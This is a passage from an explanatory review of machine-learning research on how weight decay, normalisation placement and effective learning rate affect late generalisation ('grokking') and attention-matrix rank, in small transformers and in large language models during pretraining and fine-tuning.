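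Galanti and colleagues' argument about low-rank updates doesn't apply to Muon either, because Muon gives every direction in its update the same strength. Weight decay still matters for stability, since spectral norms drift upwards under Muon without it (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026, *Muown*). The 1/λ limit on spectral norms can also restrict training in practice. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) points out that some MLP matrices in transformers can have spectral norms above 1/λ. Muon with constant decay then cannot reach the loss's own minimum.

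### Moving the normalisation layer

Singh and colleagues, who linked generalisation to compressible features, used layer normalisation to test which sizes matter. They trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113, using full batches and AdamW with weight decay λ = 1, and varied only where the network normalised its activations.

| Layer normalisation on | Generalisation |
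|---|---|
| MLP inputs | Earliest |
| MLP and attention inputs | Second of the four main variants |
| All attention inputs | Slightly earlier than with none |
| Nothing | Latest of the four |
| Value inputs only | Much earlier than with none, but later than with MLP inputs |
| Query and key inputs only | None within 10,000 epochs |

The four main variants fitted the training data at different speeds, but those speeds did not predict which would generalise first. All four ended with the periodic structure of the Fourier algorithm in their embeddings, and this structure appeared sooner in the variants that generalised sooner. Normalisation therefore changed how quickly the networks generalised much more than the kind of solution they learned. The same pattern held for a simpler form of normalisation and for three-layer transformers.

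Singh and colleagues investigated why normalising the MLP's input helps. They took the network without normalisation and measured its training loss with every input vector to the MLP rescaled to length 1. During memorisation this loss was far higher than the actual training loss, and it fell as the network generalised. The memorised solution apparently used the length of the activations as a shortcut, which normalisation removes.

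By contrast, normalising the queries and keys made attention more concentrated and stopped the network from adjusting attention's sharpness through the size of the embeddings. The Fourier algorithm has to combine both input numbers, so it works less well if attention concentrates on only one.

The experiments also complicate the account of late generalisation as a move from lazy to rich training. The effective rank of the features just before the output changed throughout training, whereas it would have stayed constant early on if the features were fixed until late. Kumar and colleagues had controlled laziness by multiplying the output by α and dividing the learning rate η by α². With AdamW, changing η also changes the step size and, because λ is multiplied by η, the strength of weight decay. At a fixed learning rate, a larger α led to earlier generalisation, although lazier training should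 delay it.

The variants that generalised earlier also came within 10% of their lowest effective rank earlier. Stronger weight decay also made both happen earlier in networks without normalisation. The simplicity account predicts this, but Singh and colleagues did not control the effective rank directly, so compressible features could again be a result of the Fourier algorithm. Normalising all attention inputs sped up generalisation slightly, but the minimum rank was no lower than without normalisation.

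### Raising the effective learning rate

In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle and colleagues attribute late generalisation to the effective learning rate. On this view, the network has to change its features to generalise, which takes updates that are large relative to its weights. Weight decay helps by keeping the weights small, and a higher learning rate should also help by making the updates larger.

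In one experiment, transformers with one attention block were trained for a million steps on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 117. Without layer normalisation, networks whose norm could change needed strong weight decay to generalise quickly and reliably. When the weights were periodically rescaled to their original norm, the networks generalised quickly and reliably without strong decay, so the norm did not have to fall below its starting value.

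However, this comparison does not isolate the effective learning rate. Without normalisation, the size of the weights also affects the scores, and rescaling substitutes for decay, as it did in the clamp experiment, where the norm mattered much more than the learning rate.

With layer normalisation, networks whose weights were rescaled to a fixed norm stopped generalising altogether. This was unexpected, because layer normalisation cancels the size of many weights, which should strengthen the case for the effective learning rate. Lyle and colleagues explain that normalisation made the inputs to attention much larger, which concentrated attention on too few positions. A network whose norm is free to change can correct this by shrinking its key and query matrices, but rescaling prevents that. The networks generalised again when the researchers applied weight decay to the gains of the normalisation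 layers.

When the gains decayed, the learning rate did control when generalisation happened. Lyle and colleagues trained networks at a rate too low for generalisation, in some runs for several hundred thousand steps, and then raised it. Raising it to 0.01 changed which neurons were active and led to generalisation, even that late in training, while raising it to 0.001 did neither. Lowering the rate again kept test accuracy at 100%.

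This is strong evidence that a larger effective learning rate can end the plateau, and it gives decay a role unrelated to simplicity. But a higher rate only moves the features faster, and Lyle and colleagues note that a network can also move from one bad solution to another. The failure with layer normalisation shows that something else must make the general solution reachable. In their networks, it was smaller attention weights, whose size still affects the output.

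The attention layers also provide the best evidence here for the simplicity account. In the networks with layer normalisation, generalisation often coincided with a fall in the rank of the attention outputs. That fall required either smaller inputs to attention or smaller key and query matrices. Lyle and colleagues did not establish whether the lower rank caused generalisation or resulted from it.

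## Does weight decay simplify large language models?

Most of these experiments trained small networks many times over on a few thousand examples, which the networks fitted almost exactly. A large language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in billions or trillions of tokens of text, most of which appear only once or a few times in training. Text is also too unpredictable to fit exactly. When D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on web text, the training loss stayed above 3, which means the model typically gave the correct token a probability below 5%. Such a model never reaches a region of zero training loss where weight decay could move the weights without raising the loss.

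Training is also short compared with the time weight decay takes to act. That run lasted 50,000 steps, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0006 and fell to 0.00006. At λ = 0.1, this amounts to 1.65 units of 1/(ηλ), enough to shrink a weight with no loss gradient to about a fifth of its initial size. The small network that learned addition modulo 17 needed about six units to generalise. So if decay simplifies language models, it has to do so while they are still learning. The nuclear-norm theorem for products of two matrices allows for this, and it makes attention layers the obvious place to look.

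### The rank of attention matrices

Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a standard text collection. They varied λ in the attention layers and kept it fixed elsewhere. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to make up 95% of their total. With AdamW, this share fell as λ rose, for both the query-key and the value-projection products. The usual λ of 0.1 lowered it noticeably compared with no decay. A vision transformer trained for 24 hours on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, showed a similar effect.

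They also varied λ separately in the MLP layers and measured perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better:

| λ in MLP layers | No decay in attention | λ = 0.1 in attention | λ = 0.25 in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Stronger decay in the MLP layers helped throughout, while attention did best at about 0.1. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore suggest tuning the two separately, and they warn that lowering the rank of attention can damage a language model. The damage here is small, since even at 0.25 perplexity was about the same as with no attention decay, or slightly better. Decay helped most in the MLP layers, which is harder to explain with the simplicity account because these layers have a nonlinear operation between their two matrices, so the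 nuclear-norm theorem does not apply to them.

Kobayashi and colleagues examined the released weights of a larger model, LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters. In most attention heads, the rows of the query matrix had nearly the same norms as the matching rows of the key matrix. The average squared norm of the two matrices was also almost equal to the nuclear norm of their product. This is what the theorem predicts once the weight penalty has turned into a nuclear-norm penalty.

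The agreement between the two norms is weak evidence that decay lowered the rank, though. There was no LLaMA 2 trained without decay for comparison, and the norms can agree at any rank, even without decay. Each head's query and key matrices have 128 rows of 4,096 entries. For two independent random matrices of that shape and equal variance, the two norms differ by less than 1%. Gradient flow without decay would preserve this initial balance, although AdamW might not.

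Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) repeated the rank measurements on larger models in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. In billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, stronger decay again gave lower rank. But at the default λ of 0.1, the attention matrices had almost full rank, unlike those in Kobayashi and colleagues' models. Raising λ to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value-projection product close to full rank. In Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-projection product hardly changed up to λ = 1.0, then collapsed at higher values as performance dropped.

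Part of the disagreement may come from how much decay each model received. Kobayashi and colleagues used small batches, so their training took about 100,000 steps. Over that many steps, λ = 0.1 shrinks a weight with no gradient roughly 300-fold. A run with larger batches takes fewer steps over the same text, so its weights decay less at the same λ. Differences in decay can't be the whole explanation, because Han and colleagues also found nearly full rank in the released OLMo-2 model, which had trained on far more text.

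The difference between the two products is also hard to explain with the theorem. Llama-2 and OLMo-2 rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text before multiplying them, so their loss depends on more than the plain query-key product. The theorem therefore fits the value-projection product better, yet that product's rank barely changed. The theorem describes a pressure, and the loss gradient may oppose it more strongly for that product.

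### Noise and optimisation

D'Angelo and colleagues argue that, in both vision and language, weight decay helps by changing how training proceeds and is never useful as an explicit regulariser. Their evidence for vision differs from their evidence for language.

In image classification, the network passes over its data many times. As in Wang and Jacot's linear networks, decay keeps the training loss above zero, so the noise from random batches persists if the learning rate is large. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the average of the noisy path then approaches a stationary point of

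L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + ησ²‖J(θ)‖²

J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, averaged over the data, and σ is the scale of the noise. On this view, the last term produces most of the benefit, and λ matters mainly because it keeps σ from vanishing.

Their results for an 18-layer network on small photographs fit this. At a learning rate of 0.001, test error stayed between 30% and 37% at every λ they tried. At 0.05, it fell from 17% without decay to 8% at λ = 0.0075. These figures are for a running average of the weights, which removes most of the noise. On a second image dataset, runs with the same product ηλ had similar test errors, and the size of J fell steadily as ηλ rose. The conjecture remains unproven. Decay also acts very slowly at a learning rate of 0.001, which could explain some of the contrast between the two learning rates. Even if the conjecture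 is true, simplicity may still matter, because a penalty on J also favours some functions over others, though this penalty comes from the noise rather than the weight norm.

D'Angelo and colleagues first checked whether language models overfit. In GPT-2 models with 124 and 774 million parameters, the gap between validation and training loss stayed close to zero with weight decay at λ = 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Decay still lowered the smaller model's final training loss. The runs with decay had higher loss for much of training, and their loss fell below that of the runs without decay only as the learning rate decreased.

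The higher effective learning rate under decay explains this pattern. It speeds up progress but also adds noise, which keeps the loss high until the learning rate drops. To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate at every step to match the effective learning rate of a run with decay. The two loss curves coincided throughout training.

That match required 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is standard for large models, the matched run without decay diverged. In a more ordinary setting, with a context of 1,024 tokens and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay also diverged, late in training, while runs with decay stayed stable. Lowering the learning rate prevented the divergence too, but slowed training.

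This is strong evidence that decay improves the loss of these models by changing the effective learning rate. It does not show whether decay also simplifies them, because two models with the same loss can compute different functions, and D'Angelo and colleagues did not compare the rank of the attention matrices in the matched runs. If the matrices had equally low rank in the run without decay, the effective learning rate would explain the rank as well as the loss.

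Han and colleagues found some overfitting in nearly single-pass training. They measured it by subtracting the finished model's average loss on its training data from its validation loss. In the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, this gap shrank steadily as the weight decay coefficient λ rose.

### Small datasets, repeated many times

The case for decay as a regulariser is much stronger when text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. With the usual λ of 0.1, validation loss rose if they repeated the data too often, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

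They then tuned λ together with the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes over the data). The last column multiplies λ by the learning rate:

| Parameters | Epochs | Learning rate η | Best λ | ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 | 0.0024 |
| 300 million | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 | 0.0048 |
| 600 million | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 0.0032 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 0.0032 |

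The best λ for the two largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, larger models always did better, and with N parameters in billions the validation loss closely followed

0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

The last column varies less with model size than λ does, because the larger models used a lower learning rate. With the common form of decay, the amount per step is almost the same for the smallest and largest models. However, all four amounts are very large for language models. At ηλ = 0.0032, a weight with no gradient halves in about 220 steps.

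Kim and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. The more models they averaged, the more epochs and the less decay worked best for each one. This suggests that decay and averaging have partly the same effect. Averaging cancels errors specific to one model, so overfitting in each model does less harm to the averaged prediction.

Several later papers agree that models trained on repeated data benefit from stronger decay. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that the best λ rose with the number of repetitions, reaching 1.6 for a 30-million-parameter model. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), λ = 1.0 gave a higher loss than λ = 0.1 at every compute budget when models saw their data once, but a lower loss when data were repeated and computation was plentiful. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*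 (2026) reports gains from a recipe that uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, applies decay to it, and reshuffles how the text is packed into sequences.

So D'Angelo and colleagues' conclusion about language models does not apply to training on repeated data, where decay clearly limits overfitting. But limiting overfitting is different from late generalisation. In Kim and colleagues' runs at the usual λ, validation loss first fell and then rose, and they do not report a second fall with further training. Strong decay improved the result by acting throughout training. They measured loss and benchmark scores but not rank, so we can't tell from their results whether the better models are simpler in the sense of the nuclear-norm theorem.

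### Fine-tuning after pretraining

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining, on smaller datasets for particular tasks. Han and colleagues asked whether decay during pretraining affects how well a model learns from this fine-tuning, a property they call plasticity. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters at different values of λ and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including mathematics and medical questions. The table gives the best λ among those they tried, with the last column based on six tasks that require written-out reasoning:

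| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last row, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.706, a large difference at this scale, but the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Decay must therefore change something about the model that pretraining loss does not measure. The first four rows conflict with the finding in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws* that strong decay always hurts performance somewhat in a single pass. The best λ evidently depends on details of the training setup.

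The advantage of stronger pretraining decay remained when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate, decay and batch size of fine-tuning. This makes it unlikely that the advantage comes from a badly chosen fine-tuning rate, which could have been the reason because smaller weights would make the fine-tuning updates relatively larger.

They offer three possible mechanisms: less overfitting, lower-rank attention, and representations that separate categories more cleanly. To test the third, they trained simple linear classifiers to recognise a text's topic or sentiment from the models' internal activations. In every layer, the classifiers were generally more accurate for models trained with stronger decay, and their accuracy correlated strongly with performance after fine-tuning. But all three properties change together as λ changes, so the experiments can't show which of them helps. The rank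 explanation is also weaker because the value-projection matrices stayed close to full rank at the values of λ that worked best.

### Looking for late generalisation at scale

In their position paper *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that late generalisation rarely arises in practice. They note that it occurs mostly in small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. Researchers who produced it with other kinds of data generally had to start from greatly enlarged weights, and attempts to find it in realistic settings had failed. They still see value in studying it as a test of broader theories, and cite as an example the numerical flaw in softmax that Prieto and colleagues found.

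Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, extended the work on late generalisation beyond arithmetic by training small transformers from scratch on synthetic reasoning tasks. According to *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025), the models learned to reason implicitly, without writing out intermediate steps, only after training far past overfitting. This adds reasoning to the tasks that show a delay, but the models were small and the data artificial, so the result does not answer the objection about practice.

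Li and colleagues looked for late generalisation in ten saved checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters that was trained on most of its data about once. They counted a training text as memorised from the step at which its loss became low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. They found no point at which the whole model began to generalise. But when they paired groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the texts had levelled off.

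The grouping produces part of this pattern. Li and colleagues sorted the benchmark questions by the training step at which the model began to answer them correctly and consistently, so each group's accuracy has to rise around its own step. They also acknowledge that, in a single pass over the training data, a low loss on a text the model has not yet seen is already a form of generalisation.

Their internal measurements are more interesting for the simplicity account. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through a few of many specialised subnetworks in every layer. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the routes of different texts became more alike, except in the last layer. The correlations between benchmark accuracy and the distance between routes were about −0.93 to −0.98, although they were based on at most ten checkpoints, which is few for such a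 comparison. A model can therefore become more uniform internally while its training loss hardly changes. Li and colleagues did not vary weight decay, so their results don't show whether it caused this change.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the instruction tuning makes it unclear whether the delay comes from pretraining, and that the study has no proper validation split. They built a validation split from pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair counted as exposed if either key phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. They trained models with 60 million parameters for 2,000 steps and recorded when accuracy on each group reached 80%. For five grammatical patterns, accuracy on the unexposed group usually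 took 100 to 900 steps longer to reach that level. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce the delay.

However, exposure may not explain the delay. A phrase counted as exposed if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so the model could reach 80% on the exposed group before seeing many of its phrases. Phrases that occur in the training text also tend to contain more common words, which a model learns sooner, and random splits do not control for that. The model had also reached only 80% accuracy on the exposed group, far from the almost perfect fit that precedes late generalisation in small networks.

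The representations did not become simpler as measured by effective rank, which was used earlier for weights. Muckatira and colleagues computed the effective rank of the differences between the model's activations for the correct and incorrect sentence in each pair, and found that it rose after generalisation for all five patterns. These differences concern one narrow skill, so rank could still have fallen elsewhere in the model, but the result is evidence against a general fall. In any case, weight decay is unlikely to have caused the delay, because even at λ = 0.1 it would have shrunk a weight with no gradient by at most 18% over the entire run.
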